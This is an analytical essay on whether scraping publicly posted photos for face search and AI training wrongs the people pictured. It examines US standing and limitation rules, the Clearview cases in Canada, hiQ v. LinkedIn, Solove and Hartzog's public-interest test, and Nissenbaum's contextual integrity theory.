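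Someone who makes a sexual fake of a classmate is to blame for it, but other people can share the blame if they made the act easier and could see it coming. *Risk and Anxiety*, an earlier article by Solove and Citron, deals with the same problem after data breaches, where a company loses customers' information and a stranger may use it for fraud. Courts struggle to recognise harm from a breach because it consists largely of risk.

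Suppose a face search service indexes ten million people, and being indexed raises each person's chance of being found by a stalker by one in 100,000. The operator can expect about a hundred victims, though it cannot know who they will be. Although stalkers would commit the harm, the operator still seems to have a part in it, because it sells searches meant for finding people.

The risk itself is less clearly a harm to the other 9,999,900 people. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has wronged the people on the road by endangering them, but most people would hesitate to say that he injured them. The risk is therefore a good reason to stop or restrict the service in advance, but it supports compensation only for people whom stalkers find and for those who have borne a cost, such as moving house or paying for protection. This argument is weaker against the maker of an image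 generator, because people who make fakes can usually supply the photo themselves.

The argument therefore fails to justify collecting photos in bulk. But it succeeds against the narrower claim that every person in a training set has suffered a loss large enough to deserve payment, a claim that plaintiffs in American courts often have to make.

### How delay defeats claims in practice

**Proof of injury.** To sue in a US federal court, a person must have standing, which requires a concrete injury. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court applied this rule to 8,185 people whom a credit agency had wrongly marked as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The court held, five to four, that only the 1,853 people whose misleading reports TransUnion had sent to businesses during the period in question could claim damages over the marks. The other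 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but no one outside the company had seen it. The court compared them to the subject of an insulting letter that its writer keeps in a drawer.

The court added that a serious and imminent risk of future harm may justify an order to prevent it, but does not by itself justify damages. For intangible injuries, the court looks for a close resemblance to a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised, such as damage to reputation or disclosure of private information.

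Someone whose face sits unused in a private training set is in much the same position as the 6,332 class members in TransUnion v. Ramirez who lacked standing to seek damages because TransUnion had not sent their misleading credit files to third parties. An OkCupid user has a better argument, because the photos did reach another company, Clarifai, but must still show that the harm resembles one courts have traditionally recognized. It does not obviously damage anyone's reputation for Clarifai to have their dating photo, and other OkCupid members could already see it. The person will usually have a stronger case after a stalker, fraudster or employer has acted, which may be too late to prevent the worst of the damage.

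Claims about broken privacy policies face a similar obstacle even apart from standing, because courts generally require a loss for a contract claim. In *Privacy and Data Security Harms*, Solove asks whether a company harms people when it breaks its policy by improperly sharing their data with another company, and answers that in most cases "courts say no".

Biometric claims have fared better in court. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that people can sue under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act without showing any injury beyond the violation of their rights, and state courts generally do not apply the federal standing rule. That year a federal appeals court also rejected Facebook's argument that users whose faces it had scanned had suffered no concrete harm. Such claims have continued since *TransUnion*. In June 2026 a federal judge allowed three groups of iPhone users to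 proceed together against Apple over face recognition in its Photos app, Bloomberg Law reported in *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit* (2026). Ana could not bring such a claim if she lived in Ohio.

A plaintiff must also connect the injury to a particular defendant. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* describes a proposed class action accusing Meta of harvesting Facebook and Instagram users' facial data to train AI models. Meta has asked the judge to dismiss it, partly because the plaintiffs cannot show that Meta used their specific photos. They may well be unable to, since Meta knows which photos it used and they don't. If courts accept this argument before Meta has to disclose its records, the developers that reveal the least about their training data will be the safest from such claims.

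The connection between a scraped photo and a later harm gets harder to prove over time, as companies delete files, employees leave, and copies multiply. If a stranger identifies Ben in 2026, the match could have come from Ana's page, a scraper's copy, a dataset or a resold archive, and each holder can plausibly blame the others.

Stein's case shows how information that emerges late can hurt a plaintiff. She sued Clarifai in Illinois in 2020 for taking her faceprint without consent. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the case in March 2021 because Clarifai had too little connection with the state. Two Illinois customers had used its software 58 times to estimate people's age and other characteristics, which earned Clarifai about seven cents. The judge also noted that Stein had not rebutted Clarifai's statement that it did not know where the OkCupid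 users lived. Five years later, the FTC alleged that the files had included each user's location, which is hard to reconcile with that statement. Stein might have lost anyway, since the judge was mainly concerned with what Clarifai itself had done in Illinois, but she had to argue without potentially important information. The dismissal left her free to sue elsewhere, for example in New York, where Clarifai is based.

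Many American states allow only one to three years to file a privacy claim. Illinois allows five years under its biometric law, its Supreme Court ruled in 2023. If that period began when OkCupid handed over the photos in September 2014, it ended in September 2019, two months after the *Times* article and before Stein sued. The judge didn't have to decide whether the suit was late, because the case ended on the question of jurisdiction.

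Courts can relax such deadlines. Under a discovery rule, the time limit starts when the person learns of the injury or reasonably should have, and courts may also pause it if the defendant concealed the facts. OkCupid's denials could help a user who sued OkCupid, but they would not necessarily extend the deadline for suing Clarifai. Some laws also set a final deadline regardless of discovery. Under the credit reporting law in *TransUnion*, people must sue within two years of discovering a violation and within five years of the violation itself.

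A discovery rule helps someone like Stein, who found out late. It helps less when a person knew about the copying all along but had no reason to mind until her life changed. If she sues early, a court may find that she has suffered no concrete injury, and if she waits for one, it may find that the deadline to sue has passed. A new misuse, such as a fake, starts a new limitations period for claims against the person who made it, but usually not for claims against whoever collected the photo.

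Most states also pause the deadline for suing until a child turns 18. If someone copied Ana's album in 2014, when Ben's child was about ten, the child turned 18 in about 2022. With a two-year deadline and no discovery rule, the right to sue over that copy would have expired in about 2024, and the child still doesn't know the album exists.

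## Whether posting in public ends the claim to privacy

Even a person who sues in time will probably face scrapers' most common defence, that the photo was already public. Clearview AI says it searches only publicly available data, and OpenAI defends its scraping the same way, according to *The Great Scrape*.

1. The photo was open to anyone.
2. What anyone may see, anyone may copy.
3. Therefore copying the photo wrongs no one.

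The first step is false in some of the best-known cases. Lapine believes a thief took her medical pictures from her surgeon's files, and OkCupid gave its members' photos to Clarifai without any scraping. But the first step is true of Ana's public album, so if the defence fails for her beach photo, the error must be in the second step or in how the defence uses the word "public".

### What "public" means

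Hartzog describes asking people to define "public" on the website of Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies the internet. Some say "where anyone can see you" or "government records", but by far the most common answer is "not private". Solove and Hartzog argue in a joint article that such answers express different ideas.

In one descriptive sense, information is public to the extent that people know it or can access it, which depends on how widely it has spread, how long it was available and how easy it was to find. Millions of people know that Taylor Swift finished a tour. A shopper in a pharmacy may glimpse which medicine a stranger picks up, but hardly anyone else could have seen it. Anyone in the world could open Ana's album, though perhaps only a dozen friends did.

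"Public" can also be an official status. A law that makes a court file or land register a public record permits people to collect and use its contents. No authority gave Ana's album this status. Her choice of the "public" setting is the nearest equivalent, but she could give permission only for herself, not for Ben or his child.

Finally, people use "public" to mean that nobody has a privacy claim in the information. A scraper who calls a photo public in this sense is assuming, rather than showing, that nobody has a privacy claim in it.

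The scraper's defence depends on shifting between meanings of "public". Most people will agree that Ana's photo was public in the sense that the page opened without a password. The scraper then treats this as agreement that she gave everyone permission to use the photo, or that no one in it has any right to object. Those are separate claims and need their own support. Helen Nissenbaum's rival account, contextual integrity, avoids the word and judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it came from.

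### Whether seeing implies copying

The second step is wrong as a general rule of law. Copyright protects many photos that anyone can see, with exceptions such as fair use. But Ana owns the copyright in the beach picture because she took it, so it doesn't protect Ben.

Scrapers have a better argument for the second step. Few people would say that a visitor who saved Ana's photo by hand had wronged her. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has argued that scraping is "simply machine-automated web browsing", since the software records only what a human visitor could. If saving the photo by hand is harmless, saving it by machine should be too.

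Solove and Hartzog reply that scale makes scraping a different kind of act. No company could have built a database like Clearview's by hand, and happening to see a neighbour leave the house is different from logging their every departure for a year. They propose treating scraping as surveillance, which the sociologist David Lyon defined as focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details in order to influence, manage, protect or direct people.

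That description fits a face search company well but CommonPool's makers less well, because they collected billions of pictures regardless of who was in them, and nobody used the collection to watch Ben. Scale matters mainly because of what it lets people do with the copies, so the reply is stronger against a face index than against an image generator.

Face search also reveals more than the page showed. A visitor to Ana's album saw a man on a beach, but face search links him to his other photos, including any with his full name and employer. Even if everyone were free to copy whatever they could see, they would not necessarily be free to work out and sell information the album didn't show.

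### Practical obscurity in the US Supreme Court

The idea of practical obscurity, that people keep some privacy in scattered information, comes from *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). Journalists had asked the FBI for its criminal history file on a man whose family business was suspected of links to organised crime. They made the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records unless an exemption applies. The journalists argued that no privacy interest remained in the file because police forces and courts had already made the individual entries public.

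The court disagreed. It saw "a vast difference" between records that a person might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. It also noted that computers can keep information that people would otherwise have forgotten.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators had obtained 127 days of phone company records without a warrant. The records showed which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to, and therefore roughly where he had been. (*The Great Scrape* describes the data as tracking car journeys, but it came from a phone.) Although anyone could have seen him in the street on any of those days, the Supreme Court held five to four that he had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the record of his movements as a whole, and that police generally need a warrant for such records.

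Neither *Reporters Committee* nor *Carpenter* forbids private companies to scrape. *Reporters Committee* concerned whether the government had to release a file, and the journalists remained free to visit the courthouses and compile the facts themselves. *Carpenter* relied on the Fourth Amendment, which restrains the government, not private firms. But both decisions contradict the scrapers' general claim that people have no privacy interest in what others can see. They also support the view that a collection can reveal more than its separate items.

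Ana's case also differs from Carpenter's because she chose to publish her album. Carpenter did nothing to create the records except carry a phone, and the court gave weight to that. The comparison is therefore weaker for people who post photos than for people like Ben's child, who had no more say than Carpenter did.

*Carpenter* might matter more directly when the police search Clearview's index, since Clearview's customers are now government agencies. But the majority called its decision narrow and said it was not questioning ordinary tools such as security cameras. Lawyers can argue that a face index is more like months of phone records than a camera, but the Supreme Court has not decided this.

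American privacy law restricts some surveillance by private parties in public places. In *Nader v. General Motors*, a court held that "overzealous" observation could invade privacy, and Georgia courts have said the same of surveillance meant to frighten or torment someone. Scrapers rarely target individuals like this. Solove and Hartzog expect most traditional privacy claims against scrapers to fail, either because the data was publicly accessible or because the scraper collected it without publicising it.

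In *Renderos v. Clearview AI*, a California court let people pursue a claim that the company had appropriated their likenesses. The judge reasoned that Clearview had used their faces as raw material for a product it sold. On this reasoning, the wrong is the commercial use of a person's face, so it matters little that the photos were public.

### What *hiQ v. LinkedIn* decided

Scrapers' best-known court victory came in a case about LinkedIn profiles. hiQ Labs collected public profiles to build a product that analysed employers' staff. LinkedIn's user agreement banned scraping, and hiQ got around the site's technical barriers. LinkedIn then sent hiQ a letter accusing it of violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and hiQ sued to keep its access.

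The federal appeals court for the western states sided with hiQ. It described the act as an "anti-intrusion statute", aimed at people who break into computers, and concluded that hiQ had probably not broken in because anyone could open the profiles without a password. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court similarly described the test for unauthorised access as whether the gates to a computer system are up or down.

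The *hiQ* ruling protects scrapers of open pages from a serious charge, but it does not establish that they may use the data however they like. It was a preliminary ruling about access, and hiQ later lost on LinkedIn's claim that it had breached the user agreement. The judges found only that, on the evidence before them, any privacy interests LinkedIn's members had were not "significant enough to outweigh hiQ's interest in continuing its business". The half a billion members were not parties to the case, and LinkedIn, which argued for their privacy, also wanted to keep a competitor away from its data.

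### How laws define public information

Legislatures have had to decide what "public" means when they write privacy laws, and they have reached different answers.

| Law | Position on a photo that anyone can open |
|---|---|
| California | Exempt, except for biometric information collected without the person's knowledge |
| Colorado | Exempt if the individual made it available to the general public, or if it is in government records |
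| Canada (federal) | Exempt from consent only if it appears in a listed source, such as a publication to which the person provided it |
| British Columbia | Exempt from consent if it appears in a publication such as a newspaper; the courts have accepted that social media does not count |
| European Union | Covered, with a special rule for sensitive data that the person "manifestly made public" |

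California's biometric exception to its exemption for public information affects a face search company that computes faceprints from scraped photos. An image generator developer who downloads the same photos without trying to identify anyone could probably still rely on the exemption. California legislators have introduced a bill to remove information gathered by "automated mass data extraction techniques" from the exemption. Solove and Hartzog recommended the bill as a model for other states in 2025, when it was still a proposal. Illinois's biometric law has no exemption for public photos, so the American Civil Liberties Union could sue Clearview over pictures that anyone could see.

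Under Colorado's wording, Ben would have an argument that Ana does not, because she made the photo public and he didn't. Federal law is inconsistent, because the credit reporting statute covers publicly available information but the main financial privacy statute excludes it.

The exclusion for publicly available information in Canada's federal privacy law is much narrower than *The Great Scrape* says. The Government of Canada's *Regulations Specifying Publicly Available Information* (2000), still in force in May 2026, limit it to telephone directories that let subscribers refuse a listing, professional directories, official registries, court records, and publications to which the individual provided the information. The regulations also restrict secondary use, because any use of information from professional directories, registries or court records must relate directly to the purpose for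 which it appears there.

Clearview tested a similar rule in British Columbia. Privacy commissioners there and elsewhere in Canada had found in 2021 that the company needed people's consent. Clearview replied that a "publication" includes blogs, social media and any other public website. The commissioners answered that this would exempt almost the whole internet from the consent requirement and weaken people's control over their own posts, which they can edit or remove.

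The province's Court of Appeal dismissed Clearview's case in February 2026. In *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, Iyer (2026) pointed out that the law lists magazines, books and newspapers as examples of publications. Their authors write the content, whereas on social media the users do. The judges only had to decide whether the commissioner's reading of the law was reasonable, so they did not rule out every other reading.

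Clearview also lost because the law requires a reasonable purpose. The commissioners had found that selling face searches was unrelated to people's reasons for posting photos and could harm them. They also found that Clearview had collected billions of faces, including children's, and that the vast majority of these people would never be linked to a crime. Iyer accepted their view that Clearview's purpose was commercial, even though it sold its service to the police. A company with a similar business would therefore have trouble meeting that requirement even if every photo it copied counted as public.

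The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has no general exemption for public information. A scraper needs one of the law's six legal grounds, such as consent or legitimate interest, even to collect a picture from a public page. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, including faceprints used to identify people and information about health, religion or sexual orientation. One exception to those rules covers data that the person has "manifestly made public".

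This clause is much narrower than the scrapers' defence. It removes the extra barrier for sensitive data, but scrapers still need a legal ground, and it applies only if the person concerned made the information public. If Ana's caption had mentioned Ben's illness, Ben would not have made it public. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, has acknowledged that large-scale scrapers can hardly check each dataset for such details. The clause is therefore a poor basis for bulk scraping, though the board also says that safeguards such as collecting less data can help a company comply.

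However, privacy law does not always stop companies from collecting the data it covers. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, saying there seemed to be no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train it. The regulator let the service return about a month later, on condition that people could have their data removed and that OpenAI checked users' ages.

### The benefits of scraping

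A rule that let anyone veto the copying of public pages would do a lot of damage. Search engines and web archives work by scraping. The journalist Julia Angwin argues that reporters need access to large amounts of public data to investigate technology companies. Much of the evidence about harm from old photos also comes from scraping. Acquisti and colleagues needed public Facebook pictures for their tests, and Hong and colleagues could audit CommonPool only by downloading it.

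Solove and Hartzog, who criticise most scraping of personal data, accept that a total ban would be a mistake. It would favour companies like Meta and Google, which hold vast amounts of their users' data and can change their terms to allow training on it. If only some countries imposed a ban, models might reflect people in the other countries more closely. Google has told a court that a lawsuit over its scraping would "take a sledgehammer" to the idea of generative AI. Google has an interest in saying so, but getting consent from every person in billions of photos would be impossible.

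Free speech is also an argument for the old rule that there is no privacy in what is already public. Anderson defends the rule in *The Mythical Right to Obscurity*, citing Americans whom police arrested for filming officers' misconduct and posting the videos. The officers wanted privacy for what they had done in public, and a broad right to obscurity could help officers like them avoid being held to account.

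In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court protected a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name from a report the sheriff's office had left in its press room. The court was unwilling to punish the paper for publishing a true fact it had obtained lawfully, even though the publication hurt the victim badly. An American law against using public facts would have to overcome that reluctance.

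Free-speech arguments are strongest when someone tells the public something it has reason to know, such as that a police officer committed misconduct. The public has no such reason to know about a five-year-old's day at the beach. Computing a faceprint and storing it in a database may not count as speech at all.

A court in Alberta, Canada, faced this question in May 2025, when Clearview argued that the province's consent rule violated its freedom of expression. According to *Breaking Boundaries*, by the law firm WeirFoulds, the judge accepted that scraping can be protected expression if it is part of a process of conveying meaning. The judge found that the rule went too far because it required both Clearview and ordinary search engines to obtain consent. The judge struck out the words that limited "publication" to things like magazines and newspapers, so posts without privacy settings counted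 as publications and needed no consent.

Sookman (2025), a Canadian lawyer, took the ruling to mean that search engines can use what people publish about themselves "without restrictions". That goes too far, because the judge kept the separate requirement of a reasonable purpose and upheld the order against Clearview for lack of one. On 4 December 2026, the Alberta Court of Appeal upheld the finding that Clearview had breached the law (Mach, 2026, *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law*). The 2025 ruling is important because the judge accepted much of the argument about public information and Clearview still lost, which shows that a court can protect search engines without approving face search.

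Search engines also draw criticism because they reduce practical obscurity by making old pages easy to find. Global News' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over ‘right to be forgotten’ case* reports that in August 2026 Canada's privacy commissioner asked the Federal Court to order Google to remove particular results from its search listings, after Google had refused. Such an order would leave the original pages online but make them harder to find. Someone who objects to face search because it destroys obscurity has to explain why searching for a name is different. One answer is that a name search requires a name, whereas face search works on a stranger in the street.

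### Judging scraping by the public interest

Solove and Hartzog propose that the law should treat mass scraping of personal data as a privilege. A scraper would have to show beforehand that the scraping served the public interest, and then follow rules that kept it to that purpose. They set out four principles:

- **Harm:** Scraping, using or passing on the data must not create an unreasonable risk to individuals, disadvantaged groups or society.
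- **Benefit:** The benefits to people must outweigh the risks and at least match what the scraper gains.
- **Process:** The decision on what to allow must be open and fair, and must include the people affected.
- **Protection:** Scraped data must keep the protections that privacy law gives other personal data, unless these unreasonably conflict with other public interests.

Convenience at work or smoother shopping would not justify scraping, and a company that claimed to keep people safe would need evidence. Legislators could also write simple rules, such as a ban on scraping for biometric purposes or an exemption for academics and journalists.

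The proposed public-interest test has a clear advantage over consent for the people in Ana's photo. Ben's child could not have agreed to anything in 2009, and a website can get Ana to click "accept" without her understanding the consequences. The test would protect all three whether or not anyone had consented. It would also allow a search engine to index the album while forbidding a company to sell searches of the faces in it.

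But it would be hard to decide what the public interest is. Clearview could point to crimes its customers had solved, and a government that buys its service is unlikely to rule against it. The fourth principle already allows exceptions for law enforcement investigations that follow due process. Requiring approval before scraping would also be awkward for journalists, who might need permission from the officials they are investigating. Solove and Hartzog suggest exempting journalists, but someone would still have to decide who counts as one.

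The benefit principle is difficult to apply to AI models because nobody knows all their uses at the time of scraping. A regulator asked to approve CommonPool in 2022 could have weighed the research its makers had in mind, but not every later use. Solove and Hartzog accept that some scraping should go ahead despite this uncertainty, provided someone steps in when harm appears. By then, developers may have trained many models on the data.

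A ban on scraping for biometric purposes with no exemption for research would have stopped Acquisti and colleagues from demonstrating the danger of face recognition. But an exemption for academics would also have covered MegaFace, the university dataset that included the Papa children. Acquisti's team needed the faces only for its own tests, whereas the MegaFace team distributed its collection. A workable exemption could allow researchers to collect photos for a study but require them to delete the photos afterwards and forbid them to share them.

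## Contextual integrity applied to scraped photos

Anyone could open Ana's album, but that does not settle who may copy it or for what purpose. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher at Cornell Tech, developed contextual integrity to deal with cases like this. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that the leading theories of privacy, developed for older problems, dealt badly with surveillance in public. She built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that goods such as money, medical care and political office each have their own rules of distribution, and that it is a kind of tyranny when success in one area lets people take the goods of another. Nissenbaum similarly argued that facts people share under the rules of one part of life should not pass freely into another.

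Nissenbaum's *Privacy in Context* (2010) argues that people care most about whether information moves appropriately, and a photo can still move inappropriately after its owner has posted it publicly. The book rejects definitions of privacy as a right to control personal information or a right to restrict access to it. Under either definition, Ana's case would fail quickly, because she used her control when she chose the public setting and the photos were never secret.

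### Contexts and the five parts of a flow

Nissenbaum restated the theory in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019). She defines a context as an area of social life, such as health care, education or friendship, with its own roles, activities and purposes. A website is not a context, since the same site can host a family album and a shop's catalogue. Each context has norms about information, many of them unwritten. For example, patients expect their doctors to keep their symptoms private, and tenants accept that a landlord will ask about their finances.

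A full description of a flow of information has five parameters:

- **Sender:** the person or organisation that passes the information on.
- **Recipient:** the person or organisation that gets it.
- **Subject:** the person it is about.
- **Type:** what kind of information it is, such as a diagnosis, a salary or a holiday photo.
- **Transmission principle:** the terms on which it passes, for example in confidence, with consent, under a warrant or for money.

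Changing a single parameter can break a norm. A churchgoer may confess a sin to a priest, but the priest may not repeat it to a third party, although the sin and the sinner are the same.

Transmission principles matter most for the claim that a photo was already public. Nissenbaum rejects the argument that street cameras are acceptable because any passer-by could see the people being filmed. She says the terms have changed, because people on camera cannot see who is looking at them, as they could in a street. She also distinguishes ten strangers who each glance into a shopper's trolley on different days from one company that records its contents every time. Consent is only one possible transmission principle, so it is not the test for every flow of information.

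### How Nissenbaum judges a new practice

Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider set out the current procedure in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*. An analyst identifies the context, describes the flow by its five parameters, finds the norms that apply and compares the flow with them. If the flow conforms, the analysis stops. If it departs from a norm, there may be a violation, and the analyst must evaluate the practice before deciding. The analyst must also evaluate the practice if no norm covers the flow, a case Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider call a lacuna.

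To evaluate a practice, the analyst first asks who gains and loses, then how the practice affects values such as fairness, autonomy and democracy, and finally whether it serves the purposes of the context. Nissenbaum's main example of the last question is medical confidentiality. If the analyst weighed only patients' interests against those of employers who want healthy staff, either side might win. But patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's and so defeats the purpose of health care. The same reasoning can go against the patient, since it allows doctors to report an infectious disease to public health officials.

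Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of the settled norm, so a company that introduces a new flow of information has to show that the new flow is better than the old one.

### Ana's album as a series of flows

Ana's album belongs mainly to the context of friendship and family. Friends may look at holiday pictures, talk about them and perhaps save one, and they expect the poster to take a picture down if someone in it asks. The public setting also let strangers look, but in 2009 Ana would have expected few to be interested.

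Even the original flow is open to criticism. Ana was the sender, but Ben and his child were also subjects, and Ben knew only vaguely that she had posted something. Many parents would want a friend to ask before posting their child's picture on a public page with a name and a location. If Ana's circle had that norm, she broke it when she posted the photo, before it was scraped.

| Flow | Sender | Recipient | Subject | Type | Transmission principle |
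|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original album | Ana | Friends and any visitor | Ana, Ben, Ben's child | Holiday photos, first names, name of the beach | For viewing, as long as Ana leaves the page up |
| Crawler's copy | The photo-sharing site | A web archive and its users | The same three | Captions and image addresses that lead to the photos | Automatic, without notice; the copy outlasts Ana's page |
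| Training run | The photo-sharing site | A model developer | The same three | Photos and captions | Automatic, without notice, to build a product |
| Face search | The search company | Police or paying customers | Whoever's face the customer uploads | Links to that person's other photos, often with a name | For a fee, without the person's knowledge |
| Resale | The site's later owner | A developer or dealer | The same three | Photos, captions, perhaps account details | Under a contract that Ana has no part in |

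The crawler's copy has a new sender, a new recipient and new terms. By 2009 people broadly accepted that search engines would list public pages and send visitors to them. A web archive goes further, because it keeps what Ana has deleted and supplies it in bulk to people she will never meet. This takes her album out of its context, but the evaluation is still fairly favourable to the archive. Historians and researchers benefit from it, and the harm to friendship is small, though people may share less if they can never withdraw anything. The archive seems justified if it honours requests for removal, but if it ignores them it has a much weaker case for keeping a picture of a named five-year-old.

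In the training run, the recipient is a company that wants examples of beaches, faces and captions, not news of Ana's holiday. That breaks the norms of sharing among friends, so the developer has to justify it. Ana loses little unless the model memorises the photo, and the model's users may gain a great deal. But a fair evaluation compares the model with realistic alternatives, such as one trained on licensed stock pictures or on scraped pictures without recognisable private people. If those models worked nearly as well, the developer would have no good reason to use family albums. If they worked much worse, the developer would have a case, and a stronger one for a medical tool than for a generator that people use to make fake nudes of their classmates. Developers hold most of the evidence and publish little of it, so it remains unclear whether the training is justified.

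Face search also changes the type of information, because it can link Ben's face to his full name and employer. The operator has to justify producing this new information, even if it collected only harmless pictures. In her discussion of inferred data, Nissenbaum compares such products to fertiliser bombs, which nobody would defend by pointing out that fertiliser and diesel fuel are innocuous.

Searches can help the police solve crimes, but they also make everyone in the index easier for strangers to identify. A cautious person would have reason to stay out of friends' photos altogether, which would damage friendship. Sale to the general public fails the evaluation. Police searches might pass under a stricter transmission principle, such as a judge's warrant, an example Nissenbaum gives. But a warrant would limit only the searches, and the company would still have to collect everyone's face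 beforehand.

Resale is easiest to judge when a site hands over photos directly, without any scraping. When OkCupid gave its members' photos to Clarifai, it changed the recipient and the terms, and its own privacy policy had stated the norm for sharing them. A plan such as Photobucket's, to license users' old uploads to AI developers, also changes the recipient and the terms, although the site's conditions may allow it.

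A company takeover is harder to describe as a flow of information. After Match Group bought Plenty of Fish, the dating site could keep the same profiles on the same computers, so it is doubtful that any information passed from a sender to a recipient. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth parameter, the use of the information. She writes that she is increasingly persuaded, partly because companies can acquire data through takeovers even where rules restrict its flow between companies. Meta's plan to train on its own users' posts raises the same difficulty, since Meta already had the photos. If use were a parameter, switching from showing pictures to friends to training software on them would count as a change even if the files never left the company.

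### Zimmer and the Facebook profiles

In September 2008, sociologists at Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles, released data from about 1,700 Facebook profiles, covering an entire first-year class at an unnamed American university. With permission from Facebook and the university, research assistants had looked up each student and saved the page by hand instead of scraping it. The team removed the names and required other researchers to sign terms of use before they could have the data.

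Michael Zimmer's *But the data is already public* (2010) explains how little protection this gave the students. Within days Zimmer, an information scholar, had identified the university as Harvard without opening the dataset, using only the team's public remarks and a codebook that anyone could download. The codebook gave the size of the class and listed degree subjects whose names only Harvard used, and the lead researcher, Jason Kaufman, had described Harvard's unusual housing system in a video. Zimmer did not try to identify individual students, but some would have been easy to find, such as the only one from Delaware and the only Iranian. Their records might include political views and sexual interests. By early October the team had stopped approving requests for the data, and the dataset was still offline in May 2010.

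Kaufman defended the project by saying that almost everything in the dataset was also on Facebook. He compared the team to someone who sits in a public square and takes notes on the people there. Zimmer replied that an observer in a square sees only those who happen to pass and learns little about them. Kaufman's team, by contrast, had a list of names and email addresses from the university and planned to return to the same students every year.

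Zimmer's most useful point is that students' information could reach new recipients. At the time, Facebook let students show their profiles only to members of their own university, and the research assistants were apparently from the same university as the students. They could view 1,446 of the 1,640 students' profiles, and an unknown number of those may have been closed to everyone outside Harvard. What a student wrote for classmates could thus end up in a file for researchers anywhere.

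Zimmer's article is an incomplete early use of contextual integrity. He cites Nissenbaum in his conclusion but groups his criticisms under four types of privacy violation from an older business study. He shows that the release probably broke the students' norms and acknowledges that the data had value, but he does not weigh one against the other. If he had, he might have approved the study on other terms, such as keeping the files at one university and letting visiting researchers analyse them there.

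Zimmer later applied the theory explicitly to another release in *New article* (2018). Danish researchers led by Emil Kirkegaard had published data on nearly 70,000 OkCupid users, including usernames, sexual preferences and answers to the site's personal questions. This release was unrelated to the photos that went to Clarifai. Kirkegaard argued that the data was already public. But OkCupid's members had answered the questions to find a partner, and the release exposed their answers to people who weren't looking for one.

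### The objection that the theory favours custom

A theory that starts from settled norms may justify whatever people are used to. Nissenbaum accepts that her approach is conservative. She defends her presumption in favor of settled norms by arguing that they usually represent a compromise between many interests, and that the evaluation can overturn the presumption. She also grants that critics may find this naive, since powerful people have a lot of influence over what becomes customary.

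In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), the American law professor Diamantis predicts that if courts adopted the theory, even neutral judges would gradually reduce people's privacy. A company that lost a case could change its practice slightly and try again, while a company that won could carry on until the practice seemed normal and judges treated it as the settled norm.

Scraping for AI could go the same way. Developers have done it for years, and one of them could argue in 2026 that everyone knows what happens to public photos. Whether that argument works depends on what counts as evidence of a norm. In *Understanding Privacy Norms through Web Forms*, Cui, Trimananda and Markopoulou (2024) inferred norms from common practice by recording what personal information each kind of form asked for, across 293,000 forms from 11,500 popular websites. Financial sites, for instance, asked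 for extensive identity details, which the law often requires them to check. Cui and colleagues concluded that sites that ask for much more than similar sites are often collecting information they don't need.

That inference is reasonable for forms, because people can see what a form asks for and can leave the page. But nobody in Ana's album saw the crawler. People cannot compromise on a practice that is hidden from them, however common it becomes, so the spread of scraping is poor evidence that a norm now permits it.

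Applying the theory to old photos also requires choosing which year's norms to use. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, a paper on how researchers apply the theory to language models, note that an analysis captures norms at one moment. Ana relied on the norms of 2009 when she decided to post and cannot go back and decide differently, so the analysis should start from those norms. Otherwise a company could improve its moral position just by keeping the photos until attitudes changed. This doesn't rule out every later use, because a developer can still try to show that a new use is better.

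Clearview's defeat in British Columbia is some evidence against Diamantis's prediction, because the finding that face search had nothing to do with why people posted photos is close to Nissenbaum's own reasoning. But a single case can't refute a prediction about the long run. Diamantis offers no other theory and allows that all the existing ones may be worse.

### Which context an online album belongs to

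Diamantis also objects that the parties to a dispute will describe the context differently. Supporters of the theory tend to treat people who use Google as researchers in a library. Google could call them consumers, and its advertisers might describe them in yet another way, and each description would be partly accurate. Ana would say she was sharing pictures with friends. The photo-sharing site could say it was running an ad-funded publishing business, and a developer could say it had found the pictures on the open web.

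Diamantis quotes Nissenbaum's 2010 book, in which she rejects the idea that social networking sites are a new context with rules of their own and holds that the duties of friendship still apply there. In 2011 Nissenbaum also warned against thinking of the internet as mainly a commercial place. These positions are reasonable, but contextual integrity has no rule that would settle the matter for a judge who disagreed with them.

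The objection is a serious problem for any firm verdict on archives or training, because those verdicts depend heavily on the choice of context, but it is much less of a problem for the verdict on face search. If Ana's album counts as a publication rather than something shared among friends, the web archive's copy probably conforms to the norms, since libraries keep publications. The case against training is also weaker, because people expect others to learn from what they publish. The case against face search hardly changes, because readers of a published album do not normally get the full name and employer of a man in the background.

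Some material written for strangers also has a fairly clear context. The people whose résumés turned up in CommonPool may well have wanted as many employers as possible to read them, but their aim was to get a job.

### Practices without precedent

Image generators did not exist in 2009, so there were no norms about them. In Nissenbaum's original procedure, the analyst compared a new practice with the older one it replaced. In 2019 she wrote that she had come to appreciate how many practices have no reasonable precursor. She now thinks that in those cases the analyst can describe the information flow and go straight to evaluating it.

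This keeps the procedure usable, but without a settled norm there is no presumption, and so no reason to make the developer prove its case. The result then depends on how the analyst weighs interests and values. Diamantis lists several from Nissenbaum's work, including autonomy, efficiency, security and freedom of speech, and points out that she does not rank them. He also quotes another critic, James Rule, who doubts that conscientious analysts would reach the same conclusion from the same facts.

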